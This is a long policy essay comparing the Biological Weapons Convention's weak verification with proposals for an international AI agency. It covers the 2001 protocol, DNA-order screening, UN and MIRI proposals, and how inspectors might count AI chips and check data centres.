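The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. The convention now binds 189 states but has no independent inspection body (Prior 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). Its support unit in Geneva has about four staff.

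A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. Russia made the first such complaint to the Council in 2022, about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an inquiry. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

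Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, explains that the chemical weapons treaty has monitoring, unlike the biological weapons treaty, because governments thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield and so cared more about detecting violations. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969.

The Soviet Union joined the Convention and secretly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson could then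 investigate in Sverdlovsk. It found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site on the same day.

Wasil and colleagues think the Soviet case suggests that the Convention relied too heavily on self-reporting. Trager thinks the ban still did some good, because scientists could no longer admit to such work and almost no government now claims to have these weapons. That seems plausible, though he acknowledges that nobody can be sure what states would have built without the treaty.

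### The protocol of 2001

Talks on a protocol, a binding addition to the Convention, began in 1995. In March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, issued a compromise draft that ran to 210 pages, according to the Arms Control Association. It had three main parts:

- **Declarations.** Each state would list the sites and activities most useful to a weapons programme.
- **Visits.** Inspectors would go to randomly chosen declared sites, and to others if a declaration raised questions.
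- **Investigations.** A member could request a short-notice inquiry into a suspect site, an alleged attack or a suspicious outbreak.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that no changes could save it. In a speech, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued mainly that there were too many places to inspect (Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of plants, which inspectors can recognise. The chemical treaty could therefore make states declare all of them, and an undeclared plant would itself look suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and that the number changed often.

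States would therefore declare only a small share of these sites, and inspectors would visit only a sample of those. If a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 200 and received ten visits a year, the average site would have a 0.1 per cent chance of a visit each year. Dando and Whitby (2025) recall that Mahley later called the chemical treaty an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations because so many delegates had taken it as their model.

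Rosenberg argued in *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the rejection, that the declared sites would matter most. She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought that a government planning to cheat would want to hide the work in a commercial plant, where it could buy equipment without attracting attention. If it had to declare the plant and might receive visitors, it would move the work to a secret site. That would be riskier and more complicated, and any sign of activity there would be harder to explain.

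The two sides also disagreed on several other points.

| American objection | Rosenberg's reply |
|---|---|
| Inspections could not show whether a state was complying. | The protocol aimed to raise or remove suspicions, which governments could then follow up with their own intelligence. Mahley himself had told Congress in 2000 that the United States never expected it to make the treaty verifiable. |
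| Visits would expose trade secrets and defensive research. | The draft banned sampling on ordinary visits and let the host control access. Other countries had reported 12 trial visits, and all concluded that they could protect confidential information. |
| States could leave too many relevant sites undeclared. | The United States had demanded many of the exemptions. |
| The protocol would weaken controls on exports of sensitive equipment. | The draft contained only guidelines on exports and left each state to decide. |

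Rosenberg has the stronger argument about secrecy, since the United States had already accepted more intrusive inspections under the chemical treaty. The argument about detection is closer. Inspections that force a cheat into hiding are less of an obstacle in biology than in the nuclear field, because a secret laboratory can be much smaller than a secret enrichment plant. John Bolton, a senior US official, later claimed that the protocol would have given proliferators "a stamp of approval", the Acronym Institute reported. His concern has some basis, since Iraq passed nuclear inspections before 1991 while it worked on a bomb. Still, James Leonard, a former US disarmament ambassador, told Congress that an imperfect protocol would make the country safer than none.

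The talks collapsed that summer. The United States opposed Tóth's draft, and China, Iran, Pakistan and Libya had also criticised it, according to the Acronym Institute. A few weeks later, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists, and five people died. The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory. Visits by foreign inspectors would probably not have stopped him, because he was authorised to work with anthrax.

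### The talks since 2022

In December 2022 the Convention's members set up a working group on how to strengthen it, putting verification back on the agenda for the first time in two decades. By the end of the group's August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group is further from success than that figure suggests, because the agreed passages are provisional until members adopt the whole document, and any member can block adoption.

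The hardest disputes are long-standing. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse sales of sensitive materials, while some importing countries want to challenge refusals. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also singles out this conflict. Delegates also disagree about who may fund the new bodies and which decisions require consensus. Iran and Russia have raised the most objections in recent sessions.

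Even if adopted in full, the draft would create one body to advise on science and another to help countries with peaceful biology, but no inspectors. On verification, members agree only that the Convention's next Review Conference, in 2027, should set up another group to discuss it. The United States wanted that group to consider only the ban itself and the duty to destroy weapons, while many others wanted a wider scope (CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)).

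The working group has one session left, on 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

The United States and Russia both say they want verification, but they mean different things by it. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer a verification system based on AI. Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, an enthusiastic blog essay, describes software that would search scientific papers, DNA orders, equipment purchases and other records for signs of weapons work. Such software might show investigators where to look, but it could not easily distinguish a weapons project from vaccine research that leaves similar records. A year later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a binding protocol with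 an effective verification mechanism, Interfax reported. He also complained about states doing military biological work abroad, a charge Russia has often made against the United States.

### Why inspectors cannot keep accounts of germs

Nuclear accounting works because uranium and plutonium do not reproduce. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes could in theory have this many descendants after ten hours:

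2²⁰ = 1,048,576

An inspector could find every vial in a laboratory's freezer and still not know whether someone had taken a drop and grown more elsewhere. Biology has no counterpart to the IAEA's significant quantities. A laboratory can also destroy a culture with heat or disinfectant before inspectors arrive.

Inspectors would learn little more from equipment, because vaccine makers, breweries and food companies all use fermenters, the tanks in which microbes grow. A list of banned organisms would not solve the problem either, because a weapon may use a microbe that nobody has yet discovered. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, writes that the threats also extend to agriculture and equipment and now include risks enabled by AI.

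Under the Convention's general purpose criterion, a state may therefore hold a biological agent only for a permitted purpose, such as medical research, and only in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule does not go out of date, but it makes inspection very difficult because vaccine and weapons projects can involve the same experiments. An inspector has to judge whether the amount and kind of work make sense for a vaccine.

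Experienced inspectors can sometimes detect biological weapons work. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq examined a plant called Al Hakam, which the government said made animal feed. They learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient laboratories use to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. Tracking ordinary supplies helped in this case, but the inspectors had exceptional powers over a defeated country with little biotechnology. In a country with a large pharmaceutical industry, the same purchases might not have stood out.

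### Smallpox stocks and investigations of attacks

The WHO already inspects the two laboratories that officially hold smallpox virus. After the disease was eradicated, countries destroyed their stocks of the virus or sent them to one of two approved collections, now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute near Novosibirsk in Russia. WHO teams normally visit each laboratory every two years to examine its containment equipment, staff training, security and emergency plans, and the WHO publishes their reports. A separate WHO committee reviews proposed research on the virus.

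The United States and Russia both have a reason to admit WHO inspectors to the laboratories that store their smallpox virus. The World Health Assembly has debated for decades whether to destroy these remaining stocks, and showing that they are stored safely strengthens the case for keeping them.

A visit to a laboratory is useful only if someone acts on the findings, as an accident in 1978 showed. That year, WHO visitors told a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England that its facilities fell short of the organisation's standards, but the work continued. Later that year Janet Parker, a photographer who worked above the laboratory, caught smallpox and died. The official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory.

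The visits also cover only the stocks the WHO knows about. In 2014 workers clearing a storage room at a US government campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, and tests showed that some was still alive. If an open government could lose track of such vials, inspectors would have little hope of finding ones a secretive government had hidden.

A separate UN mechanism covers suspected attacks. If a member state reports a chemical or biological attack, the Secretary-General can send investigators without the Security Council's approval. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance, so the UN needs no standing inspectorate. The Secretary-General last used this mechanism in Syria in 2013, when the team confirmed that someone had used sarin but had no mandate to identify who. No Secretary-General has yet used it to investigate a suspected biological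 attack.

Investigators would have to establish whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. Clues might include an unusual strain, or cases that began in several places at once. The Sverdlovsk study shows how much they could learn from where the victims had been, but Meselson's team had to wait 13 years for permission to work there. The UN mechanism also depends on the host country to admit investigators, and it covers only the use of weapons, so it would not detect a state that was still developing one.

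In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked for a review of the mechanism's rules, which date from 1989 (Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026)). The rules predate much of modern genetics, so there is a reasonable case for updating them. But a review would also give governments a chance to add a right of veto.

### DNA orders

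Scientists can now build some viruses from synthetic DNA, so guarding existing samples is no longer enough. Most researchers who need synthetic DNA send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. These companies are a convenient point of control because they can stop an order before any dangerous material exists.

To screen an order, a company uses software to compare it with the genetic sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, the company checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material. Several large manufacturers have done this voluntarily since 2009 under a common protocol. In 2024 the United States told scientists with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy.

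The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, offers DNA synthesis companies free screening software and helps to develop common standards, but it cannot compel anyone to use them. A treaty-backed agency could certify companies and test whether they stop suspicious orders. Screening can catch an unauthorised customer who orders a known pathogen, but it works less well when companies do not take part or the danger is unfamiliar.

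### High-containment laboratories

Biosafety level 4 laboratories, which have the strictest containment, handle pathogens such as Ebola. Researchers at King's College London and George Mason University counted about 50 in operation in 2023. The buildings are expensive and need special ventilation and waste treatment, which makes them fairly hard to hide. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have promised since 1986 to report such laboratories every year, but many send no report, and nobody checks the reports that others send.

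An agency could extend the WHO's smallpox visits to all of these laboratories. Visiting 50 laboratories every two years would mean 25 visits a year, less than 1 per cent of the IAEA's yearly total. Inspectors could find faulty equipment, poor training and unreported accidents.

Inspections of level 4 laboratories would miss most of the work on dangerous microbes, which takes place in laboratories with less strict containment. In 2004, for example, researchers caught SARS at an institute in Beijing that was not a level 4 laboratory, and one person died in the outbreak that followed. A safety inspection also would not show what a government was doing in another building. A state could also refuse inspection, as China did in 2021 when the WHO proposed to audit laboratories in Wuhan.

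### Enhanced pathogens and mirror organisms

Some experiments make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, announced they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics replied that an accident could start the kind of pandemic the research was meant to prevent. The US government stopped funding some of this work in 2014 and allowed funding again in 2017, with a special review of each proposal.

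Funding is therefore the main point of control. Public funders, universities and journals see proposals or results, and an agency could ask them to apply the same rules and list approved projects in a common register. This would expose a reckless experiment by a university team, but it would do little about work that a company or an army funded itself and never published.

In 2022 the WHO published a framework for responsible research in the life sciences. It advises governments, funders, institutions and journals on how to weigh the risks of an experiment and who should oversee it. Countries can adapt it to their own laws, which is useful for those with no rules. But the framework is voluntary, and the WHO cannot inspect a laboratory to check whether it follows the framework.

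Mirror bacteria present a rare chance to act before a technology exists. The molecules of life come in left-handed or right-handed forms, and a mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms to those in nature. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had hoped to create such organisms, warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria. They thought that building one was at least a decade away and recommended against trying.

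A ban on mirror life would be easier to agree on now than later, because no industry depends on these organisms and few laboratories could make progress towards them. Trager argues for standing international bodies partly because governments otherwise tend to regulate a technology only after it has spread. An agency could monitor publications and grants for early steps towards mirror life. It would have to allow research on single mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as medicines, and decide when that work became dangerous.

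### Proposals for a dedicated agency

The failed protocol would have set up an organisation much like the OPCW. In 2020 Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, the president of Kazakhstan, proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety, based on the Biological Weapons Convention and answerable to the Security Council. NTI has proposed a narrower body, a UN team to assess outbreaks of unknown origin. It would fill a gap between the WHO, which responds to disease, and the Secretary-General's mechanism, which investigates alleged attacks.

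Tokayev's agency would depend on the Security Council, where the five permanent members could protect themselves and their allies. NTI's team could study samples and genetic data that governments had already shared, but it would need permission to visit the site of an outbreak.

An agency that began with laboratory safety would probably have a better chance. Without accusing any government of making weapons, it could routinely inspect high-containment laboratories, as the WHO does with the smallpox collections, and certify DNA companies. Laboratories might accept the visits if funders and suppliers required a certificate. A military laboratory that relied on its own government for money and materials would have no such reason to let inspectors in.

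## What kinds of international AI agency have been proposed?

Researchers and politicians have proposed AI agencies that range from a panel of scientists who write reports to an inspectorate that would stop anyone from training more powerful models. The UN has so far set up only a scientific panel and a forum for discussion. More than 30 states want to explore a stronger institution, but the United States opposes global governance of AI.

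### Four models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight jobs that an international body could do and groups them into four models. The team included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as academics.

| Model | Main job | Precedents | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Assess the evidence on AI's benefits and risks | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Little research to assess; political pressure |
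| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | IAEA; International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | States may not join; AI changes faster than standards |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and share it with countries that lack it | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries; the IAEA's reserve of reactor fuel | Others could misuse the technology; access alone may help little |
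| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to make AI safer | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | Companies may withhold their models; the project may take researchers away from them |

Besides the IAEA, Ho and colleagues drew on precedents from climate science, aviation, finance and public health. They left open whether new or existing organisations should do the work.

### A panel of scientists

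Governments have gone furthest with the scientific panel, probably because it requires the least of them. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed an advisory body of experts on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended a scientific panel and a regular dialogue between governments. The advisers considered an agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules but decided against recommending one for now, though they thought governments might need it if the risks became more serious.

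In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It approved the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026), and the second is due in New York in 2027. By late September the panel had published its first thematic brief. Sada El-Balad reported that Guterres invited outside experts to contribute, including employees of AI companies.

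The panel resembles the IPCC, which reports on climate science without telling governments what to do. Governments approve the IPCC's main summaries line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown, but the process is slow. For the assessment that Ho and colleagues cite, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers. There was much less research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, and a finding about one generation of models may be out of date by the time the next arrives. Ho and colleagues therefore suggest that smaller and less formal panels might sometimes be more useful.

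Wasil thinks an agency needs governments to agree on the danger, and a panel could still help them do that. But a panel cannot make companies hand over evidence, and the companies know the most about the newest models.

### A body that sets and checks standards

The second model covers most of what people mean by an "IAEA for AI", but its powers could vary widely. In the weakest version, states would report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A stronger body would review national regulators, as ICAO does for aviation and the Financial Action Task Force does for money laundering. The strongest version would inspect large data centres itself. Ho and colleagues expect it to be harder to get states to agree to more intrusive checks.

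The aviation version has had less attention from politicians than the nuclear one, but it might be easier to set up. ICAO checks that each country has proper rules and enforces them, so it does not need to examine every aircraft. Countries have a reason to cooperate because others may refuse flights from places that fall short. An AI agency modeled on ICAO would leave governments to regulate their own companies. It would work badly where a government wanted to shield its leading company, which is the situation the IAEA was built for.

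Such an agency would also have to decide which systems to cover. Billions of people use AI, and most systems pose no global threat. A rule written for the most advanced models would soon apply to many ordinary ones, because models that led the field a year ago are now widely available. Updating the rule would require negotiations, which slow down as more countries join. Ho and colleagues suggest that a small group of leading countries could deal with urgent risks first, though other countries might then be harder to enlist. The IAEA's founders also began with a small group, and India fought over the inspection clauses once it joined.

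### An IAEA and an NPT for chips

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in his book *We, the Robots?* (2021). Like the IAEA, the agency would offer help with beneficial uses in return for limits on the most dangerous ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out how governments might build such an agency in stages.

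Belfield's proposal starts with national law. Companies would notify their government before their largest training runs, and might later need its approval. They would also protect their models from theft, report on large data centres and let outsiders test models before release. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national regimes, promote research and share benefits.

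The agency Belfield proposes would grow out of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and already work together in a network. Governments would agree on safeguards at the AI summits they hold every six to twelve months. The agency would begin by monitoring compliance and later try out inspections of data centres. The IAEA, by contrast, had wide powers on paper years before its first inspection. Belfield's order has the advantage that governments would see working tests before they had to accept inspectors. But the early stages are voluntary, so a government could take part in them for years and then refuse inspections.

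Belfield therefore adds a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, as a counterpart to the NPT. Each advanced chip would have a unique identity and be listed in a register. Auditors would trace its ownership and make random checks. Countries could import the best chips only if the agency had certified their rules for AI developers. Belfield thinks this is feasible because so few companies make the chips and the machines needed to produce them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

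This would give importing countries a strong reason to join, which most of the other designs lack. It would have much less leverage over the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The NPT has a similar weakness, since it imposes the fewest obligations on the states that already have nuclear weapons. The plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger training runs. Belfield accepts that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if developers learned to do the same work with far fewer chips, or to spread a training run over many small sites.

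### Sharing the benefits

The IAEA's founders won poorer countries' support by promising them nuclear technology, and several AI proposals include a similar offer. The Frontier AI Collaborative would pool money from governments and aid programmes to buy or develop AI for countries that cannot afford their own. Private companies may see little profit in serving poor customers or languages with few speakers, or may refuse the access local developers need. The Collaborative could negotiate for many countries at once, as Gavi does with vaccine makers. Ho and colleagues suggest more tentatively that access could also be a reward for countries that accept safety rules.

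The most useful AI models are often also the most dangerous, which makes it risky for an international agency to supply them. A model would be even harder to control than the research reactor that India used for its 1974 nuclear test, because the recipient could copy it. People also need electricity, training and local businesses to make use of AI, so an agency that supplied only models might achieve little.

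The UN has begun with training and computing power. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that a UN-supported network now has 27 centres of excellence in five regions, and that Guterres has proposed a global fund. At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants suggested that governments, businesses and philanthropies jointly pay for regional pools of the processors that run AI (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Such a pool is probably safer than giving away a powerful model, because the pool's operator can cut off users who misuse it.

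Sharing is central to China's proposal. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China offered Shanghai as the headquarters. Li presented the organisation as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries, so it resembles the IAEA's promotional work more than its safeguards.

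### A joint laboratory

The AI Safety Project in Ho and colleagues' list would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so that they could study how to prevent accidents and misuse. It would not need to build the most capable models itself, but it would depend on companies for access to theirs. Ho and colleagues also doubt whether taking safety researchers out of those companies would always be worthwhile.

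Belfield proposes a much larger project, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the most advanced training runs together. They would start with a pilot, increase the investment if it worked, then bring in the remaining projects, and finally make agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks this partnership would be safer and more legitimate than a project run by a single company or country.

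Belfield's partnership recalls the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946. Inspecting one joint facility is easier than inspecting ten rival ones. But the 1946 authority was meant to include the Soviet Union from the start, whereas the partnership would leave China out until its final stage. China would have good reason to see it as a rival's project and speed up its own.

In 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested combining a research collaboration like CERN for the last steps towards human-level AI, a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects, and a technical version of the UN in which many countries would decide how to use the results.

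### An agency to prevent superintelligence

Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published a far more restrictive draft agreement in 2025. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency and halt progress towards AI that surpasses people until developers could show how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the size of training runs and enforced the limit by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners used them. People could keep using existing AI.

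Scher's agreement is closer to the Baruch Plan than to the IAEA. The IAEA allows its members to enrich uranium as long as they declare it, but Scher's agreement would forbid the activity it covers. It would also ban some research, including work that would make the agreement harder to verify. The research ban looks the hardest part to enforce. A large training run needs buildings full of chips, but a researcher can develop a new method with a few colleagues and an ordinary computer, so inspectors would have as little to count as they do in biology. Scher and his colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

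### What governments have endorsed

The Finnish-Norwegian appeal of September 2026 is the main attempt by governments to start work on an agency with verification powers. One of the first signatories was Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who had earlier proposed the agency for biological safety. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* that the number of states behind the appeal had grown from 20 to 32 by late November. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch.

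The appeal leaves the form of the institution open. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he would prefer something like the IAEA within the UN, but did not want countries to reject the idea just because the UN was involved. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped the G7 and G20 groups of large economies would take it up because they are more focused (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman*). The choice of forum matters because China belongs to the G20 but not the G7. After an online meeting that autumn with leaders from 31 countries, experts from interested states were to discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

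France launched a separate initiative, published on 9 November as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). In it, governments, researchers and developers promise a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. The first signatories were six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign.

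Two weeks later President Emmanuel Macron said that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before they could sell in a market, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported. At present a company that breaks its promise under the Paris Call risks only its reputation. If the European Union made the principles a condition of market access, even companies that had not signed would have to follow them to keep their European customers.

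Macron was speaking by video to the Barbados summit, held in Bridgetown on 23 November. At the summit, Guterres asked governments for a worldwide framework on AI risks within a year, with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). But Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would help countries build their own safety systems, which many of them need, and would not be a treaty or a regulation. He cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams to respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. It is hard to see what independent oversight would amount to if no state had to accept it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to settle the question.

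### The American, Chinese and Russian positions

The United States rejects the idea behind most of these proposals. At the Security Council in September 2026, its representative opposed global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations, according to the Russian technology site CNews (2026). American officials have argued that a central authority would slow innovation and weaken national sovereignty. They also have a strategic motive, since President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and meant to stay ahead. International standards do take years, so the argument about speed has some force, but it applies more to detailed rules than to sharing test results or warnings.

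China called for limits and close cooperation at the same meeting. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing view served some large powers' attempt to keep their lead through monopoly. A country that is behind has more to gain from rules that restrain the leader, so China's support does not show that it would admit inspectors.

Russia has proposed a General Assembly resolution that stresses open access to AI and warns against a monopoly by a few companies and states. The resolution excludes military uses. A committee passed it in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. According to CNews, a Russian diplomat said Western countries had objected mainly to the passages on sharing technology. The dispute resembles the one over vaccines in the Pandemic Agreement and suggests that an agency offering only inspections would struggle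 to win a majority at the UN.

### What the companies ask for

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the Security Council meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and secure channels for warning about new threats. He also said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe.

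Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also called for ways for states to assess advanced models and verify what others were doing. The Biological Weapons Convention already bans states from making these weapons by any method, so a new ban would add little unless it came with the checks the Convention lacks or imposed duties on companies.

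A fairly weak agency could meet these requests. Common measurements would help the companies compare their models, and the requests Xinhua reported from the two men at the Council did not include an international body that could close a laboratory.

### Who would be bound

The proposals differ most in whom they would bind. Governments have signed only documents that create no legal duties, and the designs that would impose obligations have not been adopted.

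| Proposal | Who would be bound | To what |
|---|---|---|
| UN Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | Nobody | The panel advises and governments talk |
| Finnish-Norwegian appeal | Nobody yet | Signatories ask UN members to explore an institution |
| Paris Call | Signatories, by promise only | Common evaluation; companies also accept some outside testing |
| Guterres's framework | Nobody by law | States could use it to build their own safety systems |
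| Belfield's International AI Agency | Member states | Regulate their developers and let the agency check |
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | States that trade in advanced chips | Supply them only to countries with certified rules |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | Member states | Limit training runs, stop some research and accept checks on chips |

Some critics think the search for an agency is a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on as before (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). He wants the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. The IAEA's slow start supports his point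 about timing. National enforcement would reach the American companies that now lead the field, but it would not help the many countries that have no leading developers and no power over those abroad, which have the most to gain from an international body.

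## What could inspectors of AI check?

Inspectors could count the specialised chips that train advanced AI models, visit the data centres that hold them and measure how much electricity those centres use. Inspectors cannot yet reliably check how much computing a developer used to train a model, and experts do not agree on how to measure how dangerous a model is. Inspection could begin fairly soon, but it would work best for very large training runs, and governments would have to keep revising any limits they set.

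### Is there anything to count?

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce, and inspectors can detect them in a few specks of dust. AI is essentially software, and Afina and Lewis (2023) conclude in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that methods like the IAEA's would not work for something so intangible. They prefer a model based on drug regulation, in which companies launch a product in stages and submit to audits.

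Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. Chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. Chinese companies may also learn to make their own.

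The usual reply is that training a leading model is a physical activity, even if the finished model is only a file. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that large training runs need buildings and a lot of power, that governments can restrict access to the chips, and that engineers can count the operations a run performs. Belfield calculated in 2024 that if past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

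Afina and Lewis are right that inspectors could not usefully count finished models. But they accept that training can require supercomputers, and inspectors can visit those. Smuggling is a weaker objection, since Abdul Qadeer Khan's network smuggled centrifuge parts and the IAEA still found it worthwhile to count uranium. Horowitz and Kahn argue more convincingly that AI also improves through better methods, which need no extra chips.

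### Following the steps of nuclear safeguards

Most steps in a nuclear inspection have a counterpart for AI. The table mainly follows Ansari, who rated 20 methods on a scale from deployable to speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so they may miss progress that companies or intelligence agencies have made in secret.

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for AI | Readiness |
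|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The state lists its material and plants | Developers report large training runs and data centres | Exists, but relies on companies' own figures |
| Registry | Accounts record every shipment | A register records each advanced chip and its owner | Possible soon |
| Location | Inspectors find items where the books place them | Chips answer timed signals from known servers | Software version possible soon; tamper-resistant version needs research |
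| Seals and cameras | A broken seal shows that someone opened a container | Cameras watch the chips; a sealed unit records their work | Cameras exist; sealed units are only designs |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit plants | Inspectors visit data centres | Exists |
| Sampling | Inspectors test items chosen at random | Inspectors rerun random parts of a training run | Early research |
| Search for hidden sites | Dust samples and satellite images | Heat, electricity use, sales records and informants | Works for large sites |

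European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor any other government he examined has an independent technical way to check the compute figures that companies report. The IAEA also starts from a state's own declaration, but its inspectors can then weigh the uranium. The nearest equivalent for AI is checking the billing records of cloud companies. These show which chips a customer used and for how long, but they don't cover developers that use their own chips.

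A chip register would let inspectors check more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each country 120 days to register every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Countries would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors certified its destruction.

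Accounting for chips would be easier in one way than accounting for plutonium, because inspectors could simply count the chips. Plutonium has to be weighed, and some of it sticks to the inside of pipes. If the register lists 100,000 chips and inspectors find 99,990, exactly ten are missing. Inspectors could also check a sample, as they do with cans of plutonium. If someone had replaced 1,000 of the 100,000 chips with dummies, about 300 random checks would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 16 were dummies, inspectors would have to check about 17,000 chips for the same chance.

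Chips that companies sold before the register existed are hard to track. New ones are easier, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Taiwan has not joined the NPT, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants through an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting this arrangement for chips.

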